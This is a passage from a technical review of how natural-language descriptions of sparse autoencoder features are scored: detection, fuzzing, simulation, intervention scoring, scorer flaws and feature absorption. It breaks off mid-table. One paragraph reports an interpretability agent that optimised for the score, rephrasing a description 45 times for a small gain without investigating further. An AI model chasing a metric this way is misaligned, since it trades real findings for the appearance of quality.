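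None of these tests covers a feature's effect on the model's output. For that, Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring. They amplify a feature while the model continues a passage by up to eight tokens. The scorer reads the continuation and estimates how probable the description $z$ is as an account of what they amplified. The score is the gain over an ordinary continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

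Amplifying a feature strongly enough can force the model into the same output every time, which is trivially easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare features only at amplifications that change the model's predictions by the same amount. One Gemma feature had no simple description in terms of its inputs and scored about 0.6 on detection, but amplifying it made the model write words related to reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that seem to resist description only need a different kind of description. However, intervention scoring doesn't test where a feature is active, and eight tokens may be too few to show an effect that builds slowly over a longer text.

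### Why a balanced test hides false alarms

Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Suppose also that every description has a sensitivity of 80% (it catches 80% of the cases where its feature is active) and a specificity of 80% (it rules out 80% of the cases where its feature is inactive). In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, these descriptions would score 80%, which is higher than the median score for Gemma features.

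On a real token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. The descriptions correctly pick out 0.8 × 32 ≈ 26 of the active features. They also wrongly pick out 0.2 × 32,736 ≈ 6,547 of the inactive ones, so only one alarm in 257 is right. Higher specificity would help enormously, but the balanced test would hardly register it:

| Specificity (with 80% sensitivity) | Correct hits per token | False alarms per token | Score on a balanced test |
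|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 6,547 | 80.0% |
| 99% | 26 | 327 | 89.5% |
| 99.9% | 26 | 33 | 89.95% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten false alarms but adds less than half a point to the score. A test with only 100 inactive snippets can't measure the difference, because a description with 99% specificity would produce no false alarms more than a third of the time.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses the F1 score instead of plain accuracy because features are inactive much more often than active. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of predicted activations that are correct. But precision depends on the proportion of active examples in the test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), descriptions had an average precision of 0.85 and an average sensitivity of 0.64, but that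 precision would drop sharply on text where the features are rarely active. In the 80% example, F1 is 0.80 on a balanced test and 0.008 at the true rates.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics penalise descriptions that cover too many or too few cases. In one test, they took a correct description and added random cases until it covered twice as many, which should clearly lower its score. For a feature active on one token in 1,024, this lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, only from 1 to 0.9995. In the other test, they removed half the cases from the description. Only five metrics passed both tests, including F1 and plain correlation. Balanced accuracy, AUROC and correlation computed on a mixture of most active and random passages all failed to penalise descriptions that were too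 broad. Detection, embedding scoring and the usual form of simulation use these metrics or ones that closely resemble them.

In a further test, on units whose meaning was already known, plain correlation was the best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, while correlation on the mixture of passages was among the worst. The weakness of OpenAI's method therefore comes more from the choice of passages than from the formula. OpenAI's researchers chose the passages this way because units are so rarely active in random text.

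### Running part of a model from its descriptions

The specificity of 80% is roughly what Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, when they tried to replace part of a language model with written descriptions. OpenAI had earlier used a similar test on single neurons, replacing a neuron's activity with GPT-4's predictions and measuring how much the model's output changed. That test was too expensive to run widely, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation.

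Paulo and Belrose worked on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained a transcoder to imitate it, using 32,768 features with 32 active per token, and had an explainer describe the features. They then gave Llama 3 8B each description with each of 10,000 passages and had it rate from 0 to 9 how well the passage's last token fitted the description, which produced about 327 million ratings. They told Llama in the prompt that most tokens should have no relation to the description. They corrected the ratings, kept the 32 highest for each token, and gave them to the transcoder's decoder in place of the features' real activations. The rest of Pythia then ran as usual. If the descriptions had been accurate, Pythia would have predicted the next token almost as well as with the real activations.

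Using the transcoder with its features' real activity raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on about 25% of the data. Predicting every feature's activity from its description raised the loss further, to that of a version trained on only 10–15%, which is about as much damage as setting the MLP's output to zero. Using predicted activity for only some of the features, starting with those that had the best detection scores, gave slightly better results than setting the same share to zero. Choosing the features at random gave worse results. An SAE on the same layer's residual stream gave similar results.

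The correction they applied, quantile normalization, was necessary because Llama's raw ratings predicted far too much activity. It replaces each prediction $s$ with the true activity value that has the same rank:

$$s' = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(s)\big)$$

$F_{\text{pred}}(s)$ is the share of the feature's predictions that are no higher than $s$, and $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ gives the value at the same point in the distribution of true activity. If a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 tokens but Llama rates about 2,000 of the 10,000 above zero, normalization sets all but the ten highest predictions to zero. Without this step, replacing even 20% of the features ruined the model.

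Normalization corrects how often a feature is predicted to be active but doesn't change the order of the predictions. If eight of the ten truly active tokens are among the 2,000, normalization will remove most of them along with the false alarms unless Llama ranked them at the very top. Specificity therefore rises while sensitivity falls. The correction also needs a large sample. Paulo and Belrose used 10 million tokens to measure true activity but only 10,000 for the predictions, and many features are active only a few times in 10,000 tokens. The results were much worse with 1,000. When they took the true distribution from the same passages they were predicting, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero. However, the descriptions alone couldn't have supplied how often each feature was active in those passages.

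The experiment is a hard test because small errors on thousands of features add up on every token. Llama 3 8B is also a weak scorer by the standards of late 2026. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, replacing an 8-billion-parameter scorer with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. A stronger scorer would probably reduce the damage, but at 99% specificity it would still produce ten false alarms for every active feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the descriptions need more detail.

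### Telling a feature from its neighbours

Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features to get more detailed descriptions. Similar features can also make tests harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each feature's description on 50 examples where the feature is active, 50 random examples where it is inactive, and up to 50 more inactive examples where a feature with a similar direction is active. A description such as "the word 'stop'" could pass on the random examples but should fail on some of the added ones. Two models from different developers write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

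Neighbouring features often have the same description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The researchers had labelled 101 of them "plural nouns". Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.50 bits, and a label provides 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about seven candidates. In their notes, the researchers recorded distinctions that the labels leave out, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages".

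These numbers probably exaggerate the problem within a single dictionary. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers, and a model may well represent the same thing in several layers. Many of the labelled features also concern the same area of grammar. But ten features labelled "she" come from one place in one model, and a detection score can't show whether a description distinguishes them.

McCann proposes a score that tests whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones. For each feature, researchers would find the other features that are active on the most similar text. The scorer would then compare a text on which only the feature is active with a text on which only its neighbour is active. The description should fit the feature's own text better, and one that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. McCann estimates that this would cost roughly 32 times as much as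 detection scoring and has not yet tried it. A low score could mean that the explainer was careless or that no short phrase captures the difference between the two features, even when an ordinary phrase describes what they have in common.

### Writing new text for a feature

Researchers can also run the test in reverse. In EleutherAI's generation scoring, a language model writes ten passages to fit a description, and the score is the number that activate the feature. This catches descriptions that are too broad but misses those that are too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on several uses of "stop", including "don't stop", but not on "bus stop". If the description is just the word "stop", the model will sometimes write about bus stops, which lowers the score. If the description is "don't stop", every passage will activate the feature, even though the description leaves out the other uses.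 When 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features were tested, the text written from a significant fraction of them did not activate the feature.

When the feature does not activate on text written to fit its description, the description may be wrong, or the feature may be unreliable and miss text that fits. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two possibilities by leaving out the description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share on which the feature was active again, which they call feature sensitivity. Adding a description to the prompt lowered this share in early trials, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Feature sensitivity measures how often the feature responds to suitable text, whereas the sensitivity of a description measures how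 many of the feature's active cases the description covers.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million features from Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People then rated new snippets that had failed to activate a feature, without knowing where each snippet came from. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than to snippets that didn't fit the descriptions.

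The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that stopped activating on shortened versions of the original snippets, which removed 79% of the sample for the largest dictionaries. Average feature sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses a stricter variant, checking whether a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it, with a paraphrase of an unrelated text as the control.

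### Averages over a whole dictionary

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by sampling its features at random and averaging their scores. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, point out that this gives a feature active on every tenth token no more weight than one active on every millionth. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by $p_i$, the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active:

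$$\bar S_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i S_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active measures how well descriptions cover the features active on a typical token. Smith and colleagues show how this weighted average can differ from a simple one, using a deliberately useless dictionary. Most of its features respond to one pair of words each, and only the few others reconstruct the activation. Suppose 32,000 features track word pairs and have perfect descriptions, while 768 are active on every token and have descriptions that score zero. The simple average is 0.98. If one word-pair feature is active on each token, the weighted average is about 0.001.

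Real dictionaries show a milder version of the same pattern. Smith and colleagues trained several types of SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. As the number of active features per token rose, the weighted average scores mostly fell, while the simple averages showed no clear trend. Frequent features scored lower than rare ones at every sparsity level. The team changed the training penalty to remove features active on more than about 10% of tokens, which tended to raise the weighted scores. They were unsure whether this was a real improvement. The frequent features may mean something that nobody has worked out yet, and the new penalty may just split each one into several rarer features that are equally hard to describe.

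### Scoring without descriptions

In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, people try to pick which of five snippets doesn't activate a feature, without a description of the feature. In the version published at ICLR 2026, people averaged 64% accuracy on 105 features, and 78% when the snippets came from the strongest tenth of each feature's activity.

In the larger sample, the correlation between people's accuracy and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.77, close to the 0.83 for Claude's accuracy and slightly above the figure for Llama 3.1 70B. The correlation with detection scores stayed low, at 0.48. Because fuzzing uses descriptions and predicts fairly well which features people can recognise, the gap between recognising a feature and describing it looks smaller than it did at first.

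Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether a feature's active snippets resemble one another more than they resemble inactive ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with people's accuracy when the embedding model was given extra training, and 0.42 without it. The training examples came from features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the test isn't entirely independent of descriptions. A model trained on features that people can already describe may be worse at recognising features that people can't describe.

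The odd-one-out test can at least show whether language models recognise features that people don't. People mostly did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this sample showed little sign of such features. But all 105 features came from a model with only 135 million parameters, and a larger model would be more likely to contain concepts that people have never needed.

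## Whether the description or the feature is at fault

A feature may get a low description score because it lacks a pattern, because the explainer overlooked its pattern, or because the scorer misapplied a correct description. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by studying features more closely than an explainer does. They often find a better description, but for a large and uncertain share of features they see no pattern.

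### Patterns that explainers overlook

One feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "three wins under her belt", but its automatic description was just "belt". *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this feature to show how two tests together can expose an imprecise description. In the first, as in generation scoring, a language model writes text to fit the description. Text about trouser belts doesn't activate the feature, so the description gets a low "clarity" score. In the second, a language model rates how well existing text fits the description, and the researchers check whether text that fits activates the feature more than other text. "Belt" does well on this test, presumably because the text that activates the feature contains the word and hardly any other text in the sample does.

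Another feature responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many seemingly unrelated words. Its description scored lower on existing text as well, which suggests that the feature is at fault rather than the description, although the other words might have something in common that nobody noticed.

Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B with the same profile as the "belt" feature. On average, SAE features had lower clarity than single neurons, even though they did better on existing text. SAE features seem to be more specific than neurons, so an approximate description is less likely to produce text that activates them. Clarity also fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 features to 65,000. The researchers suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that the exact concept is hard for explainers to describe.

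Part of the problem was a weak explainer. Clarity runs from 0, when the written text activates the feature no more than random text does, to 1, when the written text always activates it more. For the smaller dictionary, the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, averaged 0.43. Puri and colleagues raised this to 0.57 with a better prompt and small changes to how they prepared the text. Clarity also varied with the explainer, from 0.39 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.61 for GPT-4o. Showing the explainer 50 texts instead of 5 added only 0.04.

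The choice of texts given to the explainer can matter more than their number. Most explainers get only the texts on which a feature is most active, and these can suggest the wrong pattern, as with the feature for protective buffers that also responded to "Buffy". Parkhamchuk and Payne studied features of Gemma-2-2B in a project that began in autumn 2025 for SPAR, an AI safety research programme. They found that the strongest activations often looked clean, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, looked different and much noisier. An explainer that gets only the strongest activations can therefore write a confident description that doesn't fit most of the feature's activity.

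Explainers also miss patterns in spelling. In the same project, an explainer described a feature as detecting "short substrings", when the feature was active on tokens ending in "u". Language models process tokens rather than letters, so they detect a shared final letter much less easily than a shared topic.

### Features that are easier to describe by their output

Some descriptions fail because the explainer looks only at the text that activates the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying this feature makes the model write about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war"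 and "culture war".

Their cheapest method needs no text at all. It treats the feature's direction $d_i$ as if it were the model's final activation and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts its final activation into token scores. The explainer writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. A second method amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most.

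Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a description matched both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text from the model under study, one written with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. The judge had to choose the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

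On the output test, using residual-stream features from Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with ordinary descriptions, which come from activating text, and about 55% to 57% of the time with descriptions from the two output methods. Ordinary descriptions did better on the input test. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%, and the best combination reached about 66% on the output test. Many low scores therefore came from giving the explainer only one kind of evidence, but roughly a third of the features still failed each test.

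The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the two descriptions had much the same meaning. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the "war" feature, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The proportions may differ among poorly described features, since this sample included only features whose descriptions had passed.

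Output methods are also limited, because they can only describe a feature using tokens in the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly on features that track a token's position in the text. Such a feature might promote no particular word, even though a phrase like "the first ten tokens of a document" would describe it exactly.

The output methods can also be used to find new inputs to test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, which therefore had no activating examples to describe. For each feature, they built about 1,600 prompts from the tokens and descriptions that the output methods had produced, and 576 of the features became active on at least one prompt. For 423 of these, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. With so many attempts and such unnatural prompts, a single activation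 isn't good evidence that a feature means anything. But the result does show that a feature can be listed as dead partly because of which texts were sampled.

### Human experts against the standard pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the automatic descriptions of the first 50 features in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary. The descriptions came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing and scoring features, with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. To pass, a description had to fit most of the feature's activity, take one or two short sentences, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 (38%) failed:

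| Failure | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that omitted paragraph breaks |
| Ignored the feature's role in predicting the next token | 7 | A description of the input when the feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "On" for a feature that responds to words related to television |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for "temporal information in formal event announcements" |

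The researchers also had a human-written description of each feature, which made it easier to see what the automatic one had missed. These 19 failures are therefore mostly failures to find or express a pattern, not evidence that the features lacked one.

They then built an agent to fix these failures. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, inspect the tokens that a feature promotes and amplify the feature. Its most useful tool wrote test sentences for a hypothesis. For one feature that seemed to track the word "video", for example, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature stayed inactive, which suggested that it tracked recorded evidence instead. Human experts in interpretability also wrote descriptions, using Neuronpedia to try out prompts and amplify features. For the 27 features with descriptions from all three methods, the average scores were:

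| Source of description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The post's summary makes the gap look larger because it compares the humans' detection score of 58% with the overall averages of the other two. Still, the human descriptions ranked first on only one of the 27 features.

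A careful description can score lower than a simpler one. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored 59%.

The extra detail can't explain such a large drop if the scorer applied the description correctly. Assume that half the test snippets activated the feature, as in a typical detection test. Delphi's score then means that at least 95% of the active snippets were recognisable from "so far" alone. The human description also covers "so far", so it should have identified those snippets too. It could have lost points only on inactive snippets containing "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. Most of the drop must therefore have come from the scorer, which was also Haiku 4.5. Parkhamchuk and Payne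 likewise think the qualifications confused it.

For another feature, a human-written description about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had held up in manual tests. Scores so far below the 50% expected from guessing suggest that the scorer found something relevant in the description but applied it backwards, or that the description was systematically wrong.

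For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the human expert's description of its effect on the next token scored 55%, while Delphi's description of its input scored 85.5%. Detection tests only where a feature is active, so a description gets no credit for explaining what the feature does. The researchers estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are better described by their output, and that automatic descriptions get all of these wrong.

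The same incentives affected the agent. It rarely amplified features, because the results didn't improve its scores. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its description 45 times for a gain of about 2%, without investigating further. As the researchers revised its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both. Puri and colleagues found a similar problem in an explainer that other researchers had trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. Its descriptions had slightly higher clarity than their own but fitted existing text much less well.

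### Whether the features or the scorer set the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the features limits how high the scores can go, though they call their evidence weak. Part of that evidence is that scores dropped as features became more diffuse, meaning that a smaller share of a feature's activations fell on its most common token.

| Share of activations on the most common token | Features | Best score | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
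|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Features that mix several concepts would be diffuse and hard to describe, so this trend would be expected if the features were at fault. But a feature with one abstract meaning, such as sarcasm, could also be diffuse, because it would be active on many different words. A weak scorer would produce the same trend, since confirming that a snippet contains "so far" only requires looking for two words, while recognising sarcasm takes judgement. Concepts that people have no word for would produce it too. The exact size of the fall is also uncertain, because three of the four groups have only five features.

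The comparison with human experts is weaker evidence for the ceiling than it seems. If all three methods had reached a limit set by the features, they should have scored similarly on the hardest ones. Delphi and the agent did, but the human descriptions scored almost 17 points below Delphi's. The human descriptions came close to the others on embedding scores, which don't require a language model to apply the description to each snippet, but scored lower on detection and fuzzing, where Haiku had to do this. The low human scores are therefore better evidence of a problem with the scorer than of a limit set by the features.

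A more direct test is to change only the scorer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, did this for simulation with 49 GPT-2 features, using 64-token passages cut so that the position of the strongest activation was uninformative. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the features' true activity. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, reached 0.33. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features, both fell to about 0.02 or less. Both scorers were therefore using the descriptions, but Llama got much less information from them. Researchers using only Llama would have attributed the shortfall to the features or their descriptions.

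High scores can mislead too. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the software marks an average of 1.9 tokens in snippets that activate a GPT-2 feature, but 3.6 in snippets that don't. Chen found that a rule given the number of marks in inactive snippets gets 96.9% right by counting marks, without using the description. The language models that had scored these tests got 83.8% right. The current version of Delphi has a similar flaw, because it always marks the same position in inactive snippets.

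The scorers don't seem to have relied much on this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests without it, the score from Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed, and there is no sign that the flaw has made the rankings in published comparisons wrong. But a fuzzing score of 80% doesn't by itself show that a description is good. Chen recommends also reporting the best score that a rule can achieve without the description. A score with shuffled descriptions is a useful second control.

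A feature's score can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with its pattern. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how far the scores reflected stable differences between features with the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

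The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score from one run to the next. An ICC near 1 means that the same features score well every time, and one near 0 means that the differences between features are mostly noise. The results for features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, were:

| What changed between runs | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
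|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Detection and simulation scores barely depended on how a description was worded but depended heavily on which example texts were drawn. On either score, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature resists description.

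The problem may be smaller in larger evaluations than the study suggests. Each collection of text had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, compared with the 30 million that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would have only about 32 examples in each collection. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so their results don't show how much a better scorer would help.

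### Features in which people saw no pattern

People can look for a pattern themselves instead of relying on the scorer. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this, which three interpretability experts used on a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, an expert saw text snippets from its whole range of activity, along with descriptions from three explainers and their scores. If the descriptions were wrong, the expert decided whether they had missed a pattern in the form of the words, missed a pattern in the context of the words, or had no pattern to find, which the paper calls "noisy activation".

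Each expert labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand in about two hours. Some of these were pairs of features that the experts checked for arbitrary splits, such as a feature for words beginning with "sta" that did not activate on "state". A classifier trained on each expert's labels then labelled the rest of the dictionary. Under the resulting labels, 45% to 51% of the features counted as well explained, 43% to 46% as noisy, and only 5% to 9% as having a pattern that the explainers had missed.

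These figures suggest that most failures come from the dictionary, as Kim and colleagues conclude. But nearly all the labels came from the classifiers. To check the labels, one of the researchers labelled 233 features more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues then scored the earlier labels against these using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers' labels 0.23 to 0.29.

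The sample contained many borderline features, so the classifiers may do better on the dictionary as a whole. Their mistakes could also have inflated the noisy share. Together, the hand and classifier labels matched the researcher's judgment for 67% to 87% of the features the researcher considered noisy, but only 55% to 75% of those the researcher considered well explained. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be when choosing between these two categories. Of the features they placed in a final category by hand, only 18% to 24% were noisy. That isn't a reliable estimate for the whole dictionary either, because the system chose which features they inspected and often picked ambiguous ones.

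A noisy label also means only that one person saw no pattern in a set of snippets. The experts spent about a minute on each feature at this stage and couldn't test an idea by entering their own text, an option one of them asked for. Features best described by their output could easily be labelled noisy, and Kim and colleagues say that such features may need their own category. A feature for a concept that people have no word for could also be labelled noisy, unless the expert recognised what the snippets had in common without being able to name it.

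At least one feature changed category when an expert reviewed it again. The explainers had agreed on the word "missing" for feature 10361, but the expert found few matches for this theme in the snippets and marked the descriptions as needing revision. The same expert later noticed that the theme appeared in other forms, such as "citation omitted", and decided that the descriptions had been right. This expert reversed two more judgements in the same way. All three mistakes came from reading the descriptions before the snippets and then looking too narrowly for the descriptions' wording.

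Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, found far more features without a visible pattern. They inspected 200 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's description was wrong for 22 of the 45 features that did have a pattern.

| Study | Pattern described well | Pattern described badly | No pattern seen |
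|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne (50 features) | 62% | 38% | Not a category |
| Kim and colleagues, by hand | 47–58% | 6–11% | 18–24% |
| Kim and colleagues, whole dictionary | 45–51% | 5–9% | 43–46% |
| Meng and colleagues (200 features) | 11.5% | 11% | 77.5% |

The rows by Kim and colleagues leave out features that divide a concept arbitrarily. The studies disagree so much that none gives a general rate. Meng and colleagues used a dictionary 16 times as large as the other two, and larger dictionaries tend to have features that are harder to describe. They also looked only at the strongest activations, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts could also amplify features and test new text. How often people see no pattern probably depends on how hard they look, but nobody has measured the difference by inspecting the same features both quickly and thoroughly.

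### Agents, trained explainers and stronger models

Agents could inspect features thoroughly at scale. *SAGE* proposes a description, tests it against the feature's activity and revises it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about features of Gemma-2-2B. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model still makes the final judgement in such systems, so its mistakes can go unnoticed. Cost is another obstacle. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or about $6,400 to $28,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

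Another approach trains the explainer to read a feature's direction instead of texts. In SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues give Gemma 3 a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:" and add the feature's direction to the model's activations at the last few tokens of the prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat d_i$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat d_i$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 0.2. They then train the layers above that point to complete the sentence with the feature's known description. After training on 48,000 features, the 27-billion-parameter version gave a description that agreed with the one on Neuronpedia for 52% of new features. Without training, the figure was under 2%. The judge was lenient and accepted any description that was broader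 or narrower than Neuronpedia's, or strongly associated with it.

In some cases, the trained model described a feature more precisely than the explainer that had seen the texts. Neuronpedia's description of one feature was "Gu followed by letters or syllables", while the trained model's was "gu- prefix", which fits a feature active at the start of words such as "guarana" and "Gucci". Reading the direction might therefore help describe the spelling patterns that text-based explainers tend to miss.

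This result provides little evidence about poorly described features, though, because Meng and colleagues filtered them out of the data. They kept only features whose activating texts had a coherent pattern that the description matched, and they held the main test features to the same standard. The trained model will produce a phrase for any direction, including one with no consistent meaning. To find out whether it can describe features that other explainers can't, researchers would have to apply it to the rejected features and check whether text written from its descriptions activates them.

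*SAEExplainer* (2026) also trains a model to describe features from their directions, using preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Its evaluation uses GPT-5.4 mini as the evaluator and includes the right kind of test, which checks whether text written from a description activates the feature.

None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026 to write or apply descriptions. Puri and colleagues found that scores rose with the explainer's ability, but the best model they tried was GPT-4o. Chen's simulation tests included Jev but no current closed language model, and Parkhamchuk and Payne used a small model for both tasks. So nobody knows how many features that now seem poorly described would still seem so with the best available explainer and scorer.

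An easy first test would be to rescore the three sets of descriptions for Parkhamchuk and Payne's 27 features with a much stronger scorer. If the human descriptions overtook Delphi's, the scorer would have been the main problem. If all three sets still scored poorly on the most diffuse features, there would be stronger evidence that those features are at fault, although they could still stand for concepts that neither the experts nor the explainers could put into words.

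## Concepts that the dictionary divides in the wrong places

An SAE can divide a concept with a familiar name among several features so that no single feature has a simple description. Training rewards some of these divisions. They are easy to miss because explainers and scorers usually deal with one feature at a time.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several specific features in a large dictionary replace one general feature in a smaller one. A "math" feature, for example, may split into "algebra" and "geometry" features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Splits like this do little harm because each new feature still has a short description.

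Feature absorption causes more trouble. A feature seems to track a concept but is inactive in some cases, where a more specific feature is active instead. For example, one Gemma feature appeared to track tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" feature also carried information about the first letter by having Gemma complete prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the activation, to get a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But on the word "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it added about as much along the S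 direction. Setting it to zero hurt Gemma's answer far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first took the S component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature made little difference. The description "the word 'short'" therefore covers when the feature is active but omits its effect on the first-letter answer.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length one. Ignoring everything else, the activation for "sand" is $g$ and the activation for "short" is $g+s$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

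| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activity on "sand" | Activity on "short" |
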